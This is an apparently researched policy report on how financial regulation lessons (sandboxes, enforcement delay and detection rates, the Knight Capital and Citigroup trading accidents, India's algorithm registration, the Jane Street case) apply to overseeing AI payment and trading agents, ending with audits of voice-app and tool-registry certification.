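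Sandbox firms had more employees than their matches and were about 5 percentage points more likely to raise money in any given quarter. But they didn't do significantly better after entering than before. Their chance of raising money in a quarter fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Hellmann and colleagues also found no significant gain when they compared only firms that entered at different times, as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

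The disagreement is hard to settle because the samples are small. Hellmann and colleagues had usable funding data for only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched firms, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Cornelli and colleagues had more firms, but their result depends on early and late entrants being similar. It seems reasonably clear that the sandbox admitted promising companies, but less clear that it made them more successful.

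Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups appeared in an industry two or three quarters after one of its firms entered the sandbox. Other firms may have learned from the regulator's decisions what it would accept. Alternatively, industries that were already growing may have produced both more sandbox entrants and more start-ups.

None of this measures whether customers were safer, because whether a product attracts investors doesn't show whether it is safe. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. To evaluate them, a researcher would need to compare complaints, fraud, refunds and customer losses for products that had been through the sandbox with those for similar products that had not.

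The signal to investors may create a risk. If people treat admission to a supervised trial as proof of quality, they may trust a payment agent that the regulator has only agreed to watch. The regulator would then have exposed more people to the product before anyone knew whether it was safe.

### Errors, delay and size

A reviewer can approve a harmful product or refuse a good one. Economists have found it easier to study mistaken refusals because these should, at least in principle, show up as lower investment. To measure the harm from mistaken approvals, someone would have to follow approved products for years, record the harm they caused, and estimate what the refused ones would have done. Mahoney and Mei don't trace what happened to the 62 companies that failed to get permission in Kansas. If most were frauds, Dolley may have benefited the state even if manufacturing grew more slowly.

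Whether a reviewer approves too many applicants or too few probably depends on what people blame it for. Mahoney and Mei argue that a state official would approve too few companies, because the official would take the blame if investors lost money on an approved company but not if the economy grew slightly more slowly. The UK regulator had a different incentive, because one of the sandbox's main aims was to attract investment to new financial firms. An agency that reviews AI agents could err in either direction, depending on whether its government wants it to prevent accidents or promote the industry.

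The harm from delay is also poorly understood. The Kansas figures combine the effects of refusals, waiting and paperwork. The sandbox study comes closer to isolating the effect of delay because it compares admitted firms with firms still waiting. If its estimate is right, waiting for admission cost a typical start-up substantial funding, which is a loss to the firm but not necessarily to its customers.

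Delay by the regulator also harms traders. The CFTC's cap on leverage took effect nine months after the agency first proposed one, and in the months just before the cap took effect, the traders using the most leverage were losing around two-fifths of their money each month.

The evidence is most direct for limits on size, partly because a limit leaves the product on the market, where researchers can observe what happens to its users. But they can observe only the limit the regulator chose. The CFTC first proposed 10:1 and settled on 50:1 for major currencies, which fewer than a fifth of trades had exceeded. The study therefore shows that a fairly loose cap helped the people taking the largest risks, but not whether the proposed 10:1 cap would have saved more money or mainly obstructed people who knew what they were doing.

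## Statistical studies of enforcement after the fact

Punishment deters a firm only as far as the firm expects it, which depends on how often violations are caught, how much violators lose and how soon. Researchers have estimated detection rates and losses for financial misconduct, and regulators publish figures on the delay. Most of the research covers insider trading and false accounting, which people do deliberately and try to hide. Many failures of AI agents will be neither deliberate nor hidden, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what the maker of a payment tool would face.

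### Laws on paper and laws in use

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public doesn't have. Investors who expect to lose money to insiders demand a higher return for holding shares, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise capital. Economists call that return the cost of equity, and it should fall if a ban on insider trading works.

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, looked for a fall in the cost of equity in the 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. Before 1990 the numbers were 34 and 9. After controlling for other differences between countries, they found that the cost of equity didn't change when a country passed its law, but fell by about 5% on average after the first prosecution.

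One prosecution can't have removed many insiders, so it presumably worked by showing that the government meant to apply the law. Another possible explanation is that governments bring their first case while modernising their stock markets in other ways. But governments probably pass insider trading laws during such periods too, and the cost of equity didn't change when they passed those laws.

An unenforced law may even do harm. *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that banned insider trading and then didn't enforce the ban. Perhaps scrupulous insiders obeyed and left the profits to those who didn't. A rule that agents must get consent before each purchase could similarly put honest developers at a disadvantage if nobody ever brought a case.

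*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) studies individual traders, using records of 530 SEC investigations and two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on more valuable tips. The threat of punishment made these insiders more careful but didn't stop them. The data can't be used to count the people who gave up insider trading altogether, because they never appear in an investigation.

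The European Union provided a better test of what happens when countries adopt the same rules. It issued two directives, one on market abuse and one on the information companies must publish. These tightened and harmonised existing laws (Leuz 2011, *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*). Member states adopted them at different times, partly because of differences in legislative procedure that had little to do with the state of their stock markets.

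*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) used these dates to estimate the directives' effect on liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price. Liquidity rose significantly, and more so in countries that implemented the directives strictly and had a tradition of stringent regulation. An earlier version of the study also found that countries with weaker regulation did not catch up, and that countries grew further apart after adopting the common rules.

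Although the timing of adoption was close to accidental, how strictly each country implemented the rules was not. Countries with demanding regulators may also have faster courts or better-informed investors, and these could have caused the extra gain. Either way, a single rule for AI agents across many countries would probably not protect users equally.

### Private lawsuits or public regulators

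Injured investors can sue to enforce the law themselves or leave enforcement to a public agency. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) compared stock markets across countries and concluded that liability rules, which help investors sue, were associated with more developed markets, while public enforcement made almost no difference. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) traces the academic debate to this study and reports that later studies found the opposite.

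Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, reached a different answer, mainly because they measured enforcement by regulators' staff and budgets. Previous research had measured it by regulators' formal powers, as a draft from the year before explains (Jackson and Roe, 2008). On that measure, two countries with identical statutes get the same score even if one regulator has 20 employees and the other has 2,000. Jackson and Roe compared staff and budgets with indicators such as the total value of listed shares and the volume of trading. They found that stronger public enforcement was associated with more developed markets. Strong disclosure rules were still associated with them too, but the earlier result for liability rules no longer held.

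About 12% of the SEC's staff left through voluntary departure programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the GAO, the US government's auditor. These departures would cause a large drop in a count of staff but no change in an index of formal powers.

Staff and budgets are a better measure than formal powers, since a power that nobody has time to use is unlikely to deter anyone. But a country with a big stock market can also afford a big regulator, so the correlation doesn't prove that spending more on regulators makes markets grow. Neither measure records what the regulator does. Counting cases only partly solves this, because a fall could reflect better behaviour, fewer investigators or new priorities. The SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025 and, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026), 348 in fiscal 2026. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued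 Decline In Enforcement Actions* notes that the agency itself calls case numbers an incomplete measure of effectiveness.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen also audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and traders who bet on falling share prices were also searching these companies for frauds like Enron's.

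The estimate depends on two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud before the scandal, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed all the fraud among them. If both hold, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

For example, if fraud came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

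Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, using four definitions:

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
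| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting cases | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with an error range of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct.

The assumption about Andersen's clients looks reasonable. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, they were no more likely than other companies to be committing fraud. The two groups again did not differ significantly from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is certainly too strong, which makes the true detection rate lower than a third. The estimate may also err in the other direction, since a nervous new auditor could insist on corrections that another would consider unnecessary. All the frauds in the study are allegations that companies settled without a verdict.

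*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives a cruder and more optimistic estimate of the chance that misconduct is punished. The number of federal enforcement actions over false accounts from 1978 to 2002 was about 40% of the number of companies that corrected their accounts. That would imply a 40% chance of punishment if every correction reflected misconduct, and 80% if only half did. Karpoff and colleagues call these estimates very rough. The calculation also leaves out frauds that were never followed by a correction, which is a bigger problem because those frauds matter most here.

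Small companies are harder to police. Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate for securities lawsuits at 29% among companies with assets below $750 million, compared with 47% among larger ones. Lawyers look for cases against companies that can afford to pay, so fraud at a small company may never lead to a suit.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in uncovering fraud than investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. If the same applies to AI agents, detection will depend heavily on who can read the logs of an agent's actions.

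The case for preventing fraud is stronger when little of it is detected, even if prevention is expensive. In their later study, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of the total value of listed companies' shares each year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting controls after Enron, cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. By their calculation, the act would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies starting a fraud by one percentage point.

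### Fines and lost reputation

Courts and regulators impose only a small part of what a company loses when its fraud comes to light. Karpoff and colleagues followed all 585 companies against which US authorities brought cases for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies themselves paid fines or settlements in only 231 of these cases, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. But the companies' shares fell by an average of 38% on the days when news of the case came out.

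Karpoff and colleagues divide that loss into three parts. About 25% was the market correcting a price that false accounts had inflated, and 9% was the expected cost of fines and lawsuits. They attribute the remaining 67% to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would now offer the company worse terms. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

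The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any errors in them. It could also include the effect of other bad news that investors learned on the same days, such as evidence that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest. But modest errors could not explain the gap between 9% and 67%.

The cases in this sample were also unusually serious. *Market Reaction to Insider Trading* (Gupta, Patel and Sane, 2026) cites Persons (1997), who found that SEC enforcement actions lowered share prices by only 0.5%. It also cites a study of British sanctions by Armour and colleagues (2017), in which reputational losses again far exceeded the fines.

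The threat of reputational loss protects some victims much better than others. The investment firm Mirova has summarised another study Karpoff co-wrote, on companies that broke environmental laws. Fines and clean-up bills mostly explained what those companies' shareholders lost, and the reputational loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The explanation offered is that fraud hurts people the company trades with, who can take their business elsewhere, whereas pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with it.

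Unhappy customers of a payment agent can likewise switch to another, but outsiders hurt by a crash that trading agents helped cause would have no business to take elsewhere. Reputation would do little to protect them, so legal penalties or limits set in advance would have to do more.

### How long punishment takes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the most detailed official figures. Its *Enforcement data* shows that it closed 36 enforcement operations in the year to March 2026, 16 of them without further action. Only seven of the 36 had taken less than two years, while 19 had taken more than four. The FCA counts from its decision to open an operation, so the time since the violation is longer.

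Recent averages are similarly long. The law firm Ashurst calculates an average of 62 months for 101 investigations closed between November 2024 and July 2025. Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* gives an average of 42 months for 2023/24. These averages probably exaggerate how long a new case will take, because the FCA has been clearing out old ones. It also reached a public outcome within 16 months in ten operations between July 2024 and March 2026, though these may have been simpler cases.

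American cases are slow too. The SEC (2026) says in its fiscal 2025 results that fraud cases often take two or more years of work to produce anything. Trials add to the delay. Steven Gallagher used Twitter to promote shares he was secretly selling, starting in December 2019. The SEC charged him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in September 2025. The year's record total of $17.9 billion in penalties and repayments came largely from a fraud case the SEC first brought in 2009, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026).

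Regulators can move much faster when they only have to stop a firm from operating. In 2025/26 the FCA imposed restrictions on firms without their consent 13 times, and such orders can take effect immediately. One stopped BeAccount, an electronic money company, from providing payment services and made it return customers' funds. The FCA acted partly because it believed BeAccount no longer met the conditions for its authorisation. It could act on that basis only because the company had needed authorisation. If an AI developer needs no permission to release a payment agent, a regulator has no permission to restrict or withdraw and might have to go to court to stop the developer.

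### Detection and delay in the deterrence condition

In the invented example of the payment tool, the firm took precautions only if its chance of having to pay, multiplied by the amount, exceeded $6.25 million. Delay weakens the threat further, because a firm cares less about a payment it may have to make years from now. The condition becomes

q · F / (1 + r)^t > $6.25 million

where q is the chance of having to pay, F the total penalty, r the firm's annual discount rate and t the number of years until it pays.

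If authorities catch a third of violations, cases take five years and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the penalty must exceed about $30 million, three times the $10 million of harm. With the most favourable figures above, a 45% detection rate and a 16-month case, it must still be nearly $16 million, so a penalty equal to the harm would be too small in both cases.

An established company could easily lose $30 million once customers' reactions are included. At the average ratio Karpoff and colleagues found, legal penalties would make up about $3.6 million of that, and lost reputation the rest. The reputational loss would also come sooner, when the news broke. The threat of this loss would not further deter the firm with $1 million in assets.

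The detection rate for AI agents could differ a lot from a third. A customer soon notices a missing $500, and PocketOS could hardly overlook the loss of its database, but they would still have to prove which company caused the loss. A tool that secretly copies passwords may leave no noticeable trace.

### Evidence from actual use

Despite its delays, enforcement can draw on evidence of how people used a product and what went wrong, which a reviewer has to imagine before release. The people who report problems have often seen them happen. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. The FCA received 1,369 reports from whistleblowers in 2025/26 and says that more than 40% of such reports led directly to action.

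Real use can also show whether a company has described itself accurately. In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, an AI company, of raising more than $42 million by misleading investors about how the company used AI. If the accusation is right, a reviewer who relied on the company's own description would have approved a product that didn't exist in that form. Similarly, an auditor had already checked the accounts of every company in the Andersen episode, but some frauds came out only when somebody with a stronger motive looked again.

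The weaknesses are most serious where the wrongdoer has little to lose. Small firms are less likely to be caught and have fewer assets, and even among the listed companies that Karpoff and colleagues studied, 34% filed for bankruptcy. A fine on a bankrupt company mostly takes money from its other creditors.

Anonymous or distant wrongdoers may escape punishment. The FCA has had two operations open for more than five years because a defendant has absconded, and the SEC set up a task force in September 2025 to pursue fraudsters based abroad. These agencies knew whom they were looking for, but someone who publishes a malicious tool under a false name may never become a defendant. A registry that checks identities before listing a tool would make the threat of later punishment more credible, even if it never examined the code.

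Enforcement also recovers only some of the money, so victims can't count on getting everything back. In fiscal 2025, the SEC obtained orders for $2.7 billion, excluding the old fraud case and amounts already covered by other courts' orders, and returned about $262 million to investors. The figures for fiscal 2026 were $1.095 billion and $731 million, according to EconoTimes. Repayments often come from earlier years' cases, so these figures don't give a true recovery rate. In one 2025 trial, a jury found a promoter liable for a $10 million scheme in which investors lost about $8 million. He had spent their money on himself and on paying earlier investors.

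Freezing assets early can prevent this. In March 2026 the FCA had 43 freezing orders in force, covering more than £66 million. But the regulator has to find the money before it is moved again, and an agent can send a payment in seconds. Usually only the bank or payment network handling the transfer can act quickly enough to prevent that kind of loss.

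## Case reports: automated traders with direct access to markets

Trading software can also lose money faster than regulators can react. Brokers have connected automated programs to stock exchanges for decades, so the rules for these programs, and the accidents that happened despite them, are the closest precedent for letting an AI agent trade. The United States requires brokers to check every order but does not review individual programs. The EU, India and China also require some step before a program starts trading.

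### The US Market Access Rule

An investor who wants to trade on a US stock exchange normally has to go through a broker. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's own systems. The industry called this naked access if nobody checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what its customers were doing.

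The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives an example of the danger. Automated programs could already send 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, if a faulty program kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each for two minutes before anyone noticed, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

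Since 2011, a broker with direct access to an exchange has had to run checks designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate another order
- the customer isn't allowed to trade that security
- it comes from someone without authority to use the system.

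The broker must keep control of these checks but can hand some to another registered broker that is better placed to run them. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the system complies with the rule.

The SEC doesn't approve trading programs, or a broker's checks, before anyone uses them. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, links to a separate requirement that people who design trading algorithms register. The algorithms themselves don't have to be registered.

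A futures exchange certifies each new contract, while a broker certifies the checks that every order must pass. A credit limit, for example, works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a simple program or an AI agent, which is useful now that retail brokers are opening accounts to agents.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

About a year after the rule took effect, Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had the kind of accident the SEC had feared. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement with Knight, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

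Knight used a program called a router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

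In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight began installing it in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

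From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without detecting that it had already filled the parent orders.

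Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

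The accident also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight checked customer orders, but mostly before they reached the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made and fell behind when trading was heavy. It didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

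A regulator's review of the new algorithm before launch probably would not have prevented the accident at Knight, because the new code worked on every server that had it. The fault lay in Power Peg, old code that Knight had meant to delete, so a reviewer would have had to inspect what was running on each machine to find the fault. The SEC thought a second technician's check of the installation could have caught the mistake. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have contained the damage even if nobody at the firm remembered the old code.

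The rule already required a limit of that kind, so the case also shows a weakness of self-certification. When Knight first assessed its own compliance, it mostly listed its existing checks and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, but because of an unnoticed drafting error it said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

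In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the firm had already lost in the accident, so the prospect of a fine can't have given it much more reason to take care. As in the PocketOS case, the threat of a loss did little to protect against a danger that nobody had recognised. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, which may have done more good than the fine.

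### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had more automatic checks than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. Two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published an account of it titled *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

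Several fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked at only one, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used –1 instead. The field showed –58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were overridable soft blocks. One soft block applied to the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system couldn't find that value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling through the list. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

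An algorithm began selling the shares in small slices, which it planned to spread over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders the trader entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them at entry | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | $163 billion |
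| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The regulators' figures are rounded, and the $1.4 billion includes sales from orders that the controls later suspended. That total was 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

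Two other teams could have caught the mistake sooner. The team that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The desk was busy calling colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

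In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the loss from the accident. In a note from 11KBW (2024), the barrister who advised the PRA described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Blocks and warnings

Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $411 billion of Citigroup's mistaken basket without anyone having to recognise the error. The soft warnings, which made up nine-tenths of the list on the trader's screen, did not stop any of the orders. The algorithm's slow pace also helped by giving the trader 14 minutes to notice the mistake.

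A soft warning relies on the person who has just made a mistake to notice it, and that person may have seen many false alarms. In November 2020 another trader on the same London desk closed a box of warnings about a basket of shares, and a price limit that shouldn't have applied then slowed the trade. The trader said such boxes appeared often because of data problems. Internal reviews that year found that managers in the region weren't monitoring when traders overrode soft blocks. Someone who has to approve an AI agent's actions all day could easily get into the same habit of dismissing warnings.

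Hard blocks only work if someone sets them in the right place. Citigroup's London system cancelled any single order above $2 billion, but it had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped every order. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion, which is almost 70 times the trade the trader intended but less than 1% of the one the trader entered. Such a limit can catch absurd mistakes without getting in the way of normal business, though it would have let through a mistaken basket worth $3 billion.

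Limits also go out of date. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, then didn't review it until after the accident more than two years later. Software changes can also disable a control. In early 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks in one system because another already performed them. A bug also switched off the control against duplicate orders, along with checks on volume and price. That May, the system generated more than a million orders in one share, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it.

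Enforcement cases can't show how often warnings or hard blocks succeed, because the public never hears about it when a trader reads a warning and cancels, or when a block rejects a mistyped order. The Citigroup case is unusual because it shows how both kinds of control acted on the same mistake, but it covers only one mistake by one trader.

### Rules for the algorithm itself

Some jurisdictions regulate the trading program as well as its orders. In the EU, the directive MiFID II and a detailed standard under it, RTS 6, have done this since 2018. A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market and have a designated person authorise its use. At first the firm may run the algorithm only within preset limits, for example on the value of its orders and the number of markets it trades on. Each year the firm must assess its systems and check that they can handle twice the busiest message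 traffic of the previous six months. It must also notify its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, but the regulator doesn't approve each program.

The UK kept similar rules when it left the EU, so the Citigroup case is a partial test of this approach. The PRA requires firms to test their systems fully. It found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed a trade through all of them, a test that could have revealed gaps in the controls. The PRA had also criticised the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018. Citigroup fixed many of the problems, but there was still no basket limit in London when the trader made the mistake. A firm that designs its own tests may miss the same dangers it overlooked when designing its controls.

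In India, a broker must get a stock exchange's permission for each trading algorithm it offers to ordinary investors, and again for any change. This rule is set out in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Exchanges must also test the algorithms in simulation and monitor how they behave. Every order carries an identifying tag, and the exchange can use a kill switch to halt all orders from one algorithm.

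SEBI doesn't regulate the companies that supply the algorithms. The exchanges vet these suppliers, and the broker is responsible for what the suppliers do through its systems. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) evaluates each supplier's background, infrastructure and systems. Suppliers' algorithms must run on the broker's own servers, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025).

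The scheme is lighter for people who program their own algorithms. They need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than ten orders a second, and they may share a registered one only with close family. Orders from slower algorithms still carry a standard tag.

SEBI also distinguishes between white-box algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and black-box algorithms, whose logic they can't. The supplier of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the supplier must register the algorithm as a new one. A trading agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box, since its user can't see why it made a decision or be sure it would make the same one again. If each update to the model counted as a change in logic, the supplier would have to register the agent again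 after every update.

SEBI planned to start the scheme in August 2025 but postponed it to October after brokers and suppliers asked for more time. When most brokers still weren't ready, SEBI (2025) let the prepared ones start and gave the rest three deadlines. They had to apply to register at least one algorithm by the end of October, complete some registrations by the end of November and join a test session by January 3, 2026. A broker that missed these deadlines couldn't take on new retail customers for this kind of trading. The scheme has applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026, eight months later than planned.

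The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced losses or accidents, but a possible loophole has already appeared. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NSE warned brokers and suppliers not to classify ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" programmers, who can run algorithms from their own computers. A broker must get a signed statement from each such customer confirming that they qualify. The penalty for not getting one is ₹5,000 (roughly $60) per customer, capped at ₹100,000, so it stops rising after 20 customers.

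Since October 2024, China's securities regulator has required investors to report to their broker before they begin program trading. The report covers their accounts, funds, type of strategy, fastest order rate and software, and the broker checks it and passes it to the exchange. Accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders a second, or 20,000 a day, count as high-frequency, and investors using them must report more, including test results and a plan for dealing with faults. This resembles registration with notice, since the exchange learns who is running a program and can contact them if it causes problems.

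Market-wide rules like these are as hard to evaluate as ESMA's were. India's staggered start might provide a comparison group, since some brokers adopted the scheme up to six months before others. But the brokers that were ready first may have been better run, so they might have had fewer accidents anyway.

### Jane Street and harmful strategies

A program can pass all these checks and still be part of a harmful strategy. In July 2025 SEBI accused four companies in the US trading group Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Kansal (2025), a lawyer writing for the University of Oxford, reports that the accusation covered 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which derivatives linked to the index expired.

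SEBI alleges that Jane Street made trades that moved the index and profited from much larger options positions whose value depended on it. In an invented example, a trader might lose ₹10 million by buying bank shares heavily in the morning and selling them in the afternoon, but move the index enough to make ₹100 million on options, for a net gain of ₹90 million. On 15 of the days in question, SEBI says, Jane Street lost nearly ₹2 billion on the trades that moved the index and accepted the loss as a cost of the scheme, according to Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*.

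Every order in such a strategy could be within the limits on price and size. A reviewer who examined a program for buying bank shares would see nothing wrong with it unless they knew what options the firm held. Even then, they would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary hedging, which also involves trading shares and options together. Before SEBI extended the system for retail investors, India's exchanges already had to approve the algorithms that brokers offered, but approval doesn't determine how a firm will combine a program with other trades.

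SEBI therefore had to act after the trading had taken place, temporarily barring Jane Street from the market and ordering the seizure of ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million). The firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI also says the manipulation continued after it sent a cautionary letter, so in its view an informal warning had not been enough.

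Jane Street denies the accusation and has appealed. In September 2026, it told the tribunal that surveillance reports by NSE had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It also asked for order logs and details of its counterparties. On October 21, more than 15 months after SEBI's order, the tribunal had not decided whether to grant that request (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). A reviewer could hardly have determined the strategy's purpose before the first trade if experts with complete trading records can disagree about it for this long.

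Registration can still make later enforcement easier, because investigators can trace tagged orders to a program and its owner. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related Indian companies of a similar scheme in less heavily traded shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). They allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profited on options. With tags, investigators in such a case could quickly identify the program that placed the futures orders, but they would still have to prove that the trades were meant to move the price.

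## Audits of app stores and tool registries for AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic check outside developers' tools before listing them in their directories, much as India's stock exchanges vet suppliers of trading algorithms. But some open marketplaces have listed almost anything a publisher uploads. Researchers have tested this kind of review by submitting products that should fail and by searching the listings for products that were wrongly approved.

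### Voice apps that broke the rules on purpose

The clearest test comes from voice assistants. Amazon and Google had to certify outside developers' voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant before customers could use them. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, submitted apps that deliberately broke the companies' content and privacy rules. Amazon certified all 234 submissions, and Google certified 148 of 381.

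The researchers knew that every app in the test should have failed, so they could measure what share the reviewers missed. A search of a store's listings can't show that share because it leaves out the bad apps the reviewers rejected. But the test doesn't show how many ordinary developers try to break the rules.

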